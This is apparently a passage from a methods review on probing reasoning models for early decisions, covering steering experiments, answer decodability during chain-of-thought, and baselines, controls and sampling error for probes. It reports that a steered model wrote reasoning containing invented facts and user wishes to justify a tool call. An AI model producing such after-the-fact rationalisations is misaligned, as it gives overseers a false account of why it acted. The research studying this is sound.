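To steer the model, Esakkiraja and colleagues used the difference between its average activations when it was about to call a tool and when it was not, much as Cox and colleagues did. They added this difference to make the model call a tool where it otherwise would not, or subtracted it to prevent a call. Each figure below is the share of 100 held-out examples in which the model's action changed at the highest steering strength.

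| Model | When2Call, call prevented | When2Call, call induced | BFCL, call prevented | BFCL, call induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true or false. This changed none of the actions in either model. The result is cleaner than the one Cox and colleagues got with random vectors, and it makes a general disturbance unlikely to explain the figures in the table. But here too the steering continued while the model wrote, so the experiment does not isolate the state before the reasoning.

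After steering, the reasoning often contained excuses for the new action. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally responded that it couldn't play music. When steered, it set the volume to 100 instead. Two other language models classified the changes in its reasoning. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had induced a tool call. They classified 53 of those as containing invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call.

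The high AUCs are harder to interpret than the steering results, because the text of the request may already reveal a lot about what the model will do. Some When2Call examples have an empty list of tools, so a classifier without any information about the model could predict that it won't call one. In the BFCL benchmark, checking whether any tool matches the request would often be enough. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include a comparison with a classifier that uses only the text.

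In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe for the decision had an AUC of 0.664, while a classifier that saw only the text had 0.631. The difference is well within the reported uncertainty, so the probe's result is weak evidence of an early decision. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. The model seems to have decided while writing its reasoning, although by then the probe could also pick up the decision from the reasoning itself.

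The same study fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe on that version at the end of the prompt had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for predictions from the text. The high score is expected because the next token was the decision itself.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Whether an answer is readable early also depends on how hard the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They used multiple-choice questions with four options from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They tried to predict the model's final answer from the reasoning up to a given point in three ways:

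- A probe predicted it from the activations.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another language model read the text so far and said which answer the reasoning had settled on, if any.

Ordinary linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance at every layer and position. Boppana and colleagues think a token at an arbitrary point in a long text is unlikely to carry the answer. They had more success with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines the activations using these weights and predicts the answer from the result. Because this probe uses the whole text up to that point, its success doesn't show that any particular token carries the answer.

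On the easy questions, both the probe and the interrupted model could accurately give the final answer from the beginning, well before the reader of the text could identify it. On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that the rates of improvement of the probe and the reader differed by 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on the easy questions and 0.227 on the hard ones.

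The interrupted answers make the finding more convincing because they involve no trained probe. The probe was trained on MMLU questions, so its poor start on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions might only have meant that it transferred badly, but the model's interrupted answers also started near chance. Still, being able to answer at once is different from having decided. A person who knows the capital of France can name it without having thought about it beforehand, and the model may likewise settle on an answer only when it is asked for one.

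A classifier that sees only the text is less likely to match the probe on these questions than on tool calls, because it would have to work out the answers itself. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the answer was less readable at the start of the reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

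### The next mention and the final answer

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) raises an objection to reading answers from the middle of a reasoning text. A model that weighs several candidate answers writes their names as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe at that point will predict the answer correctly whether or not the model has decided on it.

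To separate the two possibilities, Han and colleagues trained probes for two targets at the same token. Suppose a model choosing among five suspects will eventually name Finch, but first writes "It could be Heron, except that...". At the token before "Heron", one probe has to predict the next candidate the model will mention, Heron, and the other has to predict the final answer, Finch. The probes differ only in their labels. A signal for the upcoming word would help the first probe, and a signal for a settled decision would help the second.

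Most of their experiments use DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles whose descriptions mention each candidate once and in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. The researchers prompted Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out their reasoning. They kept only puzzles that the model solved, and in each they chose the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided that it had not yet named the right one.

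The two targets need different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability 1/K. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would do better, succeeding with probability 1/(K − 1). With five suspects, the two levels are 20% and 25%. Han and colleagues then compared how far each probe exceeded its own level, and called the difference the emission gap:

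gap = [accuracy on next mention − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. The first probe's margin over chance was therefore about 70 percentage points larger than the second's. The researchers dropped the third row of the table, which comes from logic puzzles about the order of objects, because too few cases met the condition that the right answer had not yet come up.

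| Model and task | Cases | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, object ordering | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 |

These figures come from the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, where the next word is bound to be readable. But the pattern already appeared at layer 20 of 32, where the probe for the next mention reached 90.6% and the probe for the final answer reached 21.2%.

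The low final-answer scores don't establish that the signal is absent. Han and colleagues counted the final answer as readable only if the score was at least three standard errors above chance. Qwen3.5-4B's score was 1.7 standard errors above chance, and Llama's, by the same formula, was about 2.1, which many researchers would take as a sign of a weak effect. Han and colleagues also planted signals themselves and showed that the probe could have detected a moderately strong answer signal, at least in the form they planted.

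Han and colleagues also measured how well a probe could predict Qwen3.5-4B's final answer as the model approached its first mention of that answer in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the mention, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Someone who saw only the last figure might think the probe had found the decision, when the model was just about to write the word.

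In an exploratory experiment, the researchers also replaced the layer 20 activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then mentioned the second candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about as rarely as with no replacement. This makes it clearer that the next mention can change while the final answer stays the same, though replacing everything the model uses to produce the next word should change that word.

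This may not do much to undermine the case for early decisions, because DecisionDepth puzzles seem to require the reasoning. The probe could not detect Qwen3.5-4B's final answer at the end of the prompt, and Llama did no better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning. If the model has not solved the puzzle when it mentions the first wrong candidate, then the probe for the final answer scored low because there was no final answer to detect, and it was not picking up the upcoming word instead.

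The objection therefore applies mainly where the next mention and the final answer coincide. Cox and colleagues probe the model at the colon before the reasoning, usually many tokens before the answer, and Esakkiraja and colleagues also probe a token before the reasoning starts, so an imminent mention is a less likely explanation for their results. A looser version of the objection might still apply, since a probe at the colon could be detecting what the model is about to write about the question in the first sentence of its reasoning, which may favour one answer.

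### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues found a contrary case in Qwen3-8B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, let it reason at length and used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. They tested every token of the reasoning where the model would refer, within the next 64 tokens, to an option letter other than its final answer. They fixed the rules in advance, but only after two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks.

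The probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on 467 others. At layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline, which always gave the most common letter, by 23.0 percentage points. The probe for the final answer beat its own baseline by 62.8 points. At layer 31, the margins were 17.3 and 57.6 points.

These margins exaggerate the difference, because the final answer stays the same throughout the reasoning while the next letter keeps changing. Even the best single guess for each question would match the next letter only 57.7% of the time. But the final answer was still readable. At tokens before the model had referred to any option letter, the probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

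The two results don't contradict each other, but they can't be compared directly. The researchers used different models, tasks and types of probe, tested different tokens, and defined the targets and chance levels differently. The models also differed in whether they used their built-in reasoning mode. Any of these differences might have reversed the order.

An attempt to separate the causes by crossing two models with two tasks failed, because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. With Qwen3.5-4B on the MMLU questions, however, the final answer was again easier to read than the next mention at layer 19, by 35.6 points. In the same model on DecisionDepth, the next mention had been much easier to read, which suggests that the reversal does not require a different model. Han and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, since they wrote the rules for it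 after earlier training checks had failed.

Task difficulty may be part of the explanation. The model can recall the answers to many MMLU questions before it starts to reason, as Boppana and colleagues found with larger models, but it has to work out the answers in DecisionDepth. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by using the same probe and choice of tokens on both tasks.

### The option the model did not choose

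If a model weighs its options before deciding, its activations might also contain information about the option it rejects. Sion looked for this in Gemma-4-31B-it, using small artificial text mazes. The model chose between two actions, A and B, each leading along its own path to a reward. From the activations at the last token before the answer, a probe predicted which of six labels marked the second place the model would have reached on the path it did not take. Sion tested the probe on 293 pairs of mazes in which the rejected path differed but the right choice stayed the same, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both mazes right.

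The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the pairs, less than the 2.8% expected from random guessing. A much simpler baseline, which used only seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B, succeeded on 19.5%. Even a score of 15% from the probe would therefore not have been evidence that the model was imagining the other path.

The failure is weak evidence about what Gemma represents, however. In follow-up tests, the same kind of probe could not even identify labels that appeared in the maze's description, while ordinary linear probes could read the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy. Part of the problem was how the probe represented the labels. Sion had used the model's input vectors, which carry no context. When he replaced these with activations from where the labels appeared in the text, a probe got both mazes right in 68.8% of pairs.

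That result might have come from the probe decoding the choice and deriving the alternative from it, since only two places in each maze are two steps from the start. A rule that found the one on the chosen path and picked the other was right in 81.8% of pairs.

Sion therefore built new pairs of mazes in which the rejected path splits in two and only one branch leads to a reward. The rewarded branch differs between the two mazes, but the chosen path and the activations that represent the candidates stay the same, so the choice no longer reveals which branch is rewarded. On these mazes, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. The same setup identified the first place on the chosen path among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, so the method was working. In this model, the choice could be detected just before the answer,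 but a good test found no sign of the rejected alternative.

### What a claim of an early decision has to show

A probe can support the claim that a model decides early only if it predicts the model's own answer even when that answer is wrong. Han and colleagues could check this for Qwen3-8B, which answered 102 of their MMLU questions incorrectly. On those questions, the probe's prediction matched the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

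Cox and colleagues don't report such a breakdown, but their figures imply something similar for anachronisms. After reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of those questions correctly. A probe that detected only the correct answer would therefore have an AUC of about 0.67 if the model said "yes" and "no" equally often, and at most 0.84 whatever the split. The actual AUC was 0.988. Unless most of the errors were replies that the researchers could not parse, the probe must have predicted many of the model's wrong answers. The Blocksworld probes can't be tested this way because Men and colleagues excluded the incorrect plans.

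Researchers also need to check that the probe isn't just detecting another target that correlates with the model's choice at the same position. Inside a reasoning text, the obvious alternative is the next candidate the model will mention. Researchers need to test the probe at tokens where that candidate differs from the final answer, and calculate a separate chance level for each target. The next mention can be readable at those tokens too, as long as the final answer is clearly readable. Before the reasoning starts, the alternative is more likely to be something in the prompt, such as whether any of the available tools fits the request. The useful cases are then those in which the model calls a tool that doesn't fit, or ignores one that does.

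Of the results here, the one for Qwen3-8B comes closest to meeting both requirements, but even that result does not show when the model chose its answer. On the 242 questions where tokens before and after the model's first mention of its eventual answer could be compared, the probe was right 73.1% of the time before the mention and 90.0% after it. For some questions, the model may not have chosen an answer until it wrote it down.

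## Against what chance level should a probe be judged?

The same probe score can support or undermine a claim, depending on the baseline. In *Why2Speak*, for example, a probe applied before Qwen3-8B began reasoning was better than a coin toss at predicting whether the model would speak, but hardly better than a classifier given only the text.

### Guessing without the activations

The lowest baseline is uniform guessing, which is right 1/K of the time when there are K options, or 25% for the four moves in the grid example. A probe that beats this baseline may only have learned which option is most common.

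Always giving the most common answer can be much more accurate than guessing uniformly at random. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports both baselines for five language tasks. In one task, the probe had to tell whether two phrases in a sentence referred to the same thing. Uniform guessing would be right 50% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would be right 78.33% of the time. A probe with 75% accuracy would therefore do worse than always giving the more common answer.

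The choice between these two baselines can change a conclusion. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studied models that generate a few internal vectors between looking at an image and answering a multiple-choice question. In five versions of the model, linear probes on one of these vectors predicted the answer letter 32.5% to 41.9% of the time. The researchers concluded that the answer was not decodable there, mainly because probes at the point where the model answers scored 48.7% to 69.1%. That conclusion stands if one letter is right 40% of the time, but if there are four equally common letters, chance is 25% and a score of 41.9% means the answer is partly decodable.

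Some measures, such as balanced accuracy and AUC, give no advantage to always predicting the most common class. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a predictor that always gives the same answer scores 1/K, where K is the number of classes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to keep chance at 50% although its two classes are split 42 to 58.

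The baseline also rises when more than one answer counts as correct. In the open five-by-five grid, 16 of the 24 squares have two best moves. If either counts as correct, uniform guessing succeeds (16 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/4)/24 = 41.7% of the time, not 25%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this type of correction for probes that pick the best of several candidate answers, and sets chance at 28.18%.

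A better guess also uses position. An agent in the top left corner of a grid can only move right or down, so even a guess that ignores the reward should be right about half the time there. *Refit the Probe* (2026) calculates the best guess at each position of a sequence for three artificial tasks. For a task based on the six possible orderings of three objects, this guess is right 17.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for uniform guessing. The difference could be much larger for an agent that always starts from the same square.

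Position can also be a hidden cue in a reasoning text, because activations near the end may be more likely to contain the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to recognise activations that would make a model answer correctly if copied into a run without reasoning. As one control, they shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. This preserves whatever position alone can predict, so any score above the control's must come from something else.

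### Shuffled labels

In the usual version of this control, researchers shuffle the training labels at random, train the same probe on them and test it as before. Shuffling leaves the probe nothing to learn, so a score better than guessing points to a fault in the procedure, such as test data leaking into training.

The risk of such a fault is greatest when there are few examples. The probes in *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so they could have fitted any labels perfectly in training. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out examples and also reran the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. The real score then has to exceed the range of scores from the shuffled labels. With 200 reruns, the smallest p-value their formula allows is 1/201, or about 0.005.

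Probes trained on real labels usually beat probes trained on shuffled labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a three-way probe on 13 language models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on the activations for pairs of country names to predict whether the two countries share a border. Accuracy was 81% to 87% with real labels and 49% to 52% with shuffled labels.

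But the border probe also reached 85% with Word2Vec, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and this beat three of the five language models tested. The probes evidently found real information about borders, but most of it was available without a language model's processing. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this, because it destroys the labels' link to the input as well as to anything the model computes from it.

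### Networks with random weights

Researchers can measure how much a network's training contributes to a probe's accuracy by applying the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights. When Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a linear probe on the random copy identified parts of speech with 38.84% accuracy, about three times the 12.58% achieved by always guessing the most common one. The probe reached 89.56% on the trained network, so most of its success depended on training.

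Probes on a trained model do not always score higher than probes on a random copy of it. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) tested six models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When the probes identified stages of sleep or a person's emotions, random copies of half of the models did as well as the trained versions or better. In those cases, a high score is not evidence of what the model learned.

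A decision probe should still use the trained network's moves as labels when the activations come from the random copy. If the probe predicts those moves equally well from both networks, it must be working them out from traces of the input. The trained network might still encode its decision, however, because a random network scrambles its input but may retain most of the details, whereas a trained network can discard details irrelevant to its task.

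### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A network would have no reason to encode these tags, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences if it can recognise each word and memorise its tag. Shuffled labels, by contrast, follow no rule that a probe could apply to the test data.

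They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

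Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The table shows the linear probe's results on both layers and on an untrained network that received the same word vectors.

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argued that the two probes reach similar accuracy for different reasons. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and the control task shows that words are easier to identify from the untrained network. The layer 2 probe can identify words less easily, so it must rely more on what the network has computed from the sentence.

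Researchers still use selectivity. Barez and colleagues define it the same way and treat a high value as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property.

Li and colleagues objected that the control score depends on the network supplying the activations as well as on the probe. When they repeated the control task on GPT-2 with random weights, the score fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for an MLP probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear one. Some of what looks like memorising by the probe is therefore due to how clearly the activations identify each word.

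Their own method, which trains a short prefix that gets GPT-2 itself to output the label, gave contradictory results under the two controls. Its selectivity was only 19.8 points, the lowest of the three methods, which suggests that it learns a lot by itself. Yet on the random network it scored 13.14%, barely better than always giving the most common answer, while the two ordinary probes scored 38.84% and 47.89%. The objection matters less for Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relied on control scores differing between sets of activations. It mainly means that selectivity depends on both the probe and the network, so it is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

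The term "control task" is also now used more loosely. Liétard and colleagues use it for their shuffled labels, and subtract the probe's score on them from its score on the real labels to get "selectivity". *Refit the Probe* does something similar with whole sequences of labels, and its control scores stay within about 0.3 percentage points of the best guess by position. Both controls are little more than another estimate of chance, and do not measure memorising by the probe.

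A control task for a decision probe needs a recurring part of the input. In the grid example, one could assign a random move to each of the 25 possible reward squares, then test the probe on new walks with the same reward squares. A high score would mean that the probe can map a reward square it can identify to an arbitrary move, whether or not the network has done so.

### Predicting the choice from the input

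When a probe is used to show where a network makes a decision, the most important comparison is with a predictor given only the network's input. A deterministic network's input determines its choice, and the activations usually carry much of that input, so a probe may compute the choice from them before the network has computed it.

Suppose layer 1 of the grid network encodes that the reward is x squares to the right of the agent and y squares above it, but the network has not yet computed a move. A linear probe on that layer can give "right" a score of x, "left" −x, "up" y and "down" −y. The direction in which the reward is furthest away gets the highest score, and in an open grid this is always a best move. If the network also tends to cover the longer distance first, the probe will predict most of the network's moves from layer 1, before the network has made a decision.

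The other controls would not expose this. With shuffled labels, the probe would fall to chance. A network with random weights might not have computed x and y, so the trained network would look better. The control task would be hard for the probe because random moves for 25 squares don't follow any simple rule in x and y, so selectivity would be high.

A rule that calculates x and y directly from the input would expose the problem, because it would predict the moves as well as the probe does. For text, the usual equivalent is a classifier that uses word counts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares several baselines for a probe that had to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed.

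| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Classifier using weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer 11 probe beats guessing by 53.6 percentage points but beats the word-count baseline by only 9. Most of its lead over guessing could come from the words themselves, and only the 9 points are evidence that the network made the emotion easier to read.

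The result depends on how good the input baseline is. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares a probe for unsafe prompts with the best of four baselines, which use single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, and prompt length. Jeon and colleagues' study of brain recordings used signal strength in five frequency bands as the baseline, and none of the six models beat it at identifying emotions or imagined movements.

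One can also train a probe on the activations together with simple features of the input, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does, and see whether it beats a probe trained on the features alone. Comparing separate probes is ambiguous, because a probe on the activations might match the baseline's score but be right on different examples.

An input baseline can be made arbitrarily strong. A large enough network trained on the same inputs could copy every choice of the original, and then no probe could beat it. A reasonable compromise is to compare the probe with an input predictor of the same form and with any simple rules people can think of for the task. Word counts, for example, are a strong baseline for tool calls but a weak one for a logic puzzle.

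A probe can fail to beat the baseline even when the decision is present. If a simple rule predicts 98% of the network's moves, a probe can beat it by at most two percentage points. Testing on inputs where the rule fails avoids this problem. In the grid, a wall between the agent and the reward can force the agent to move away from the reward at first. A probe that had only learned the direction of the reward would then predict the wrong move.

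### Guessing a whole plan

Uniform guessing is an especially poor baseline for sequences of moves, because consecutive moves are not independent. Suppose that an agent's most common first move is "right", which it makes 40% of the time, and that it repeats each move with probability 0.7. These numbers are invented. A predictor that always answers "right" five times in a row will get the whole sequence correct with probability

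0.4 × 0.7⁴ = 0.096

or 9.6%. Uniform guessing would succeed with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A fixed answer that uses no information about the grid is nearly a hundred times better.

This matters for the decoders that Arghal and colleagues trained to predict the route of GPT-OSS-20B through a grid. Using activations from before the reasoning, their best decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. The only chance level they give is 0.25^N for N moves. They don't report how often one could predict the moves correctly by guessing the most common route, repeating one move, or using the positions of the agent and the goal. The decoder's score is about 75 times their chance level but below the 9.6% in the invented example.

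Whether a fixed guess would match the decoder depends on how straight the routes were. If all four first moves were equally common, always guessing the same direction would match the decoder's 7.3% if the chance of repeating a move was about 0.74. If one first move made up 40% of cases, a repeat chance of 0.65 would be enough. Repeat chances this high seem plausible in open grids and less so in mazes with many turns, and the test set included both. The actual figure could be calculated from the recorded routes without using the model's activations.

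The probe's 66.49% accuracy in predicting the first move after reasoning is stronger evidence. A fixed guess could match it only if the agent made the same first move in about two thirds of the cases. The goal's direction might still predict the move about as well, since the agent usually moves towards the goal when nothing is in the way. The 41.5% accuracy before reasoning is much weaker evidence, and would be barely above the frequency of the most common first move in the invented example.

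### Sampling error and the best of many sites

Even against the right baseline, a score from a limited test set is uncertain. If a probe has a true accuracy of p and is tested on n independent examples, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A measured score falls within two standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time. For a score of 7.3% on the 300 test routes of Arghal and colleagues, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the range is roughly 4% to 10%. A chance level of 0.1% is far outside that range, but one of 9.6% is inside it. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the routes averaged 4.93 moves and some must have ended before the fifth, leaving fewer than 300 to score.

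When a probe and a baseline are tested on the same examples, any difference in their accuracy comes from the examples that only one of them gets right. If, out of 300 grids, the probe alone is right on 40 and the baseline alone is right on 20, the probe leads by 20/300, or 6.7 points. The standard error of that lead is √(40 + 20 − 20²/300)/300, or about 2.6 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. It would be less convincing if the researchers had tried many probes and reported the best one.

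A search for where a decision is held normally involves many probes. The grid network has 303 sites. If none of them had any information about the move and each probe was tested on 300 grids, every probe would have an expected accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If their errors were independent, the best of the 303 would score about 32%, and a site would have to reach about 34% to keep the risk of any false discovery at 5%. Neighbouring sites usually have similar activations, so their errors are not independent and the best score is inflated by less than this. The 7.3% is also the highest of six scores for five moves, from three sizes of decoder, each applied before and after reasoning.

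The solution is to choose the site on one set of examples and measure its score on another. Jeon and colleagues found that choosing the best layer by its test score instead raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether an internal layer scored higher than the model's output layer. This mistake could easily lead to a false claim about where a network holds a decision.

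Picking the layer with the peak score doesn't always inflate the result much. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tests 12 layers per model and chooses the layer for each group of test words by its accuracy on the other groups. In that paper, picking the peak instead raises the score by an average of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the layers really differ, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

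### Mazes and questions shared between training and test

All these calculations assume that the test examples are new. If an agent takes ten steps through each maze and the researcher splits the steps at random into training and test sets, most test steps will come from mazes that are also in the training set. The probe can then predict which way the agent went from activations that identify the maze, even if they don't encode a decision. All steps from the same maze should therefore go into the same set.

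The same applies to text. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the activations from one question together because activations from the same reasoning text are strongly correlated. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and leaves whole types of scenario out of training, so that a probe can't rely on familiar settings.

Shuffling the labels of individual steps may fail to reveal this leak, because the maze then no longer predicts the label and the probe's score falls to chance. A better check is to give each maze one random move as the label for all its steps. If the probe can predict these labels on the test data, it is recognising mazes, as Hewitt and Liang's probes recognised words.

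Steps from the same maze also make the test set less informative than its size suggests. If each maze contributes m steps whose errors have a correlation of ρ, then n steps are worth only about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 mazes, ten steps from each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 steps are worth about 545. At an accuracy of 25%, the standard error is then 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.8.

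Testing on a clean split still shows only that the probe works on new examples of the same kind. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUC of 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks that needed the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks that needed a different type.

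## What does a partly successful probe show?

Many probe scores are well above chance and well below 100%. For example, the best decoder that Arghal and colleagues trained on GPT-OSS-20B predicted the model's next move in a grid 66.5% of the time. Suppose that this score comes from a large test set and that chance is 25% for the four moves. Several quite different situations would still produce the same score, so it doesn't show that the move is about two-thirds represented at the site.

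### Three ways to score 66.5%

In the simplest situation, the move is perfectly readable in a share f of the cases and the probe guesses in the rest. With K equally common options, its accuracy A is then

A = f + (1 − f)/K

which can be rearranged as

f = (A − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K)

For A = 0.665 and K = 4, f is 0.415/0.75, or about 55%. Lucky guesses account for the other 11 percentage points of the score. If the probe can do better than uniform guessing when it can't decode the move, for instance by predicting a move that is correct in 40% of those cases, 0.4 replaces 1/K and f falls to 44%.

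The formula gives a value for f even if the cases don't divide in this way. The score would also be 66.5% if every case were weakly readable, with one move always 66.5% likely given the activations and each of the others about 11% likely. It would also be 66.5% if the activations identified the move in 33% of cases and narrowed it down to two equally likely moves in the other 67%, since 0.33 + 0.67/2 = 0.665.

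The probe's confidence can help tell these situations apart. A linear probe gives each move a probability, so researchers can sort the test cases by the probability of the probe's top choice and score the more and less confident halves separately. If the sorting works perfectly, the expected accuracies are as follows.

| Situation | More confident half | Less confident half |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of cases readable, guesses in the rest | 100% | 33% |
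| Every case weakly readable | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 33% readable, two moves left in the rest | 83% | 50% |

With 300 test cases, each half has 150 and the standard error of its accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points, so even a modest test set could separate the three. Comparing accuracies is safer than looking at the probabilities. An overfitted probe may give a probability of 0.99 to moves that are right only 70% of the time, yet still rank the cases in a sensible order.

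A flat result is harder to interpret than a steep one because it measures the probe's confidence, not the network's. A probe of the wrong form could have low confidence in every case even if the network had made a decision in each one.

Splitting the cases by difficulty gives a second test that does not rely on the probe's confidence. In the experiments of Arghal and colleagues, the model played worse as the grids became larger or more densely walled. It chose an optimal move every time in open grids but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Decoder accuracy close to 100% in open grids and close to 25% in mazes would favour the first situation. Equal accuracy would count against it, though not decisively, since the readable cases might differ from the others in some way other than difficulty. Each group also needs its own baseline, because the direction of the goal predicts the move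 much better in an open grid than in a maze.

Arghal and colleagues report neither the decoder's confidence nor its accuracy at each level of difficulty, so any of the three situations could explain their 66.5%. Boppana and colleagues' probe, for example, could predict the answers to easy questions before the reasoning but was near chance on hard ones. If they had averaged the results, the answers might have seemed partly readable for all the questions.

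### When the network chooses at random

A probe can also fall short of 100% because the network draws its action at random. Let p(a | x) be the probability that the network takes action a on input x, and let g(x) be the action that the probe predicts. Since no activation reflects the draw, the probe is right with probability p(g(x) | x), which is at most the probability of the network's likeliest action. Averaging over all inputs gives

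A ≤ C, where C is the mean of max_a p(a | x)

Luck can push a measured score above C on a small test set, but no probe can beat C on average.

Suppose that the network gives its likeliest move a probability of 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half. The ceiling C is then 70%, and a probe that scores 66.5% could improve by only 3.5 points. To take the ceiling into account, C replaces the 1 in the denominator of the earlier formula:

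f = (A − 1/K)/(C − 1/K)

This gives 0.415/0.45, or 92%, instead of 55%. Here f is the share of cases in which the probe finds the network's most likely move. The calculation assumes that this share is the same whether or not the network strongly favours one move.

The ceiling also complicates the test of confidence. If the network always gave its most likely move a probability of 0.665, a perfect probe would always be 66.5% confident. Its results would match the second row of the table, even though no information about the network's preference would be missing. Researchers would have to compare the probe's probabilities with the network's own to notice this.

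The relevant probabilities are the ones the network samples from. Many language models divide their output scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature below 1 makes the most likely option even more likely. At 0.7, the setting Arghal and colleagues used, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.73, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.06, which raises the ceiling for such a case from 60% to about 73%.

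GPT-OSS-20B samples randomly both while it writes its reasoning and when it gives its answer. Arghal and colleagues note that after the reasoning, the probability of the chosen action is close to 1. Random sampling at that point must therefore allow a decoder close to 100% accuracy, so it can't explain why theirs missed a third of the moves.

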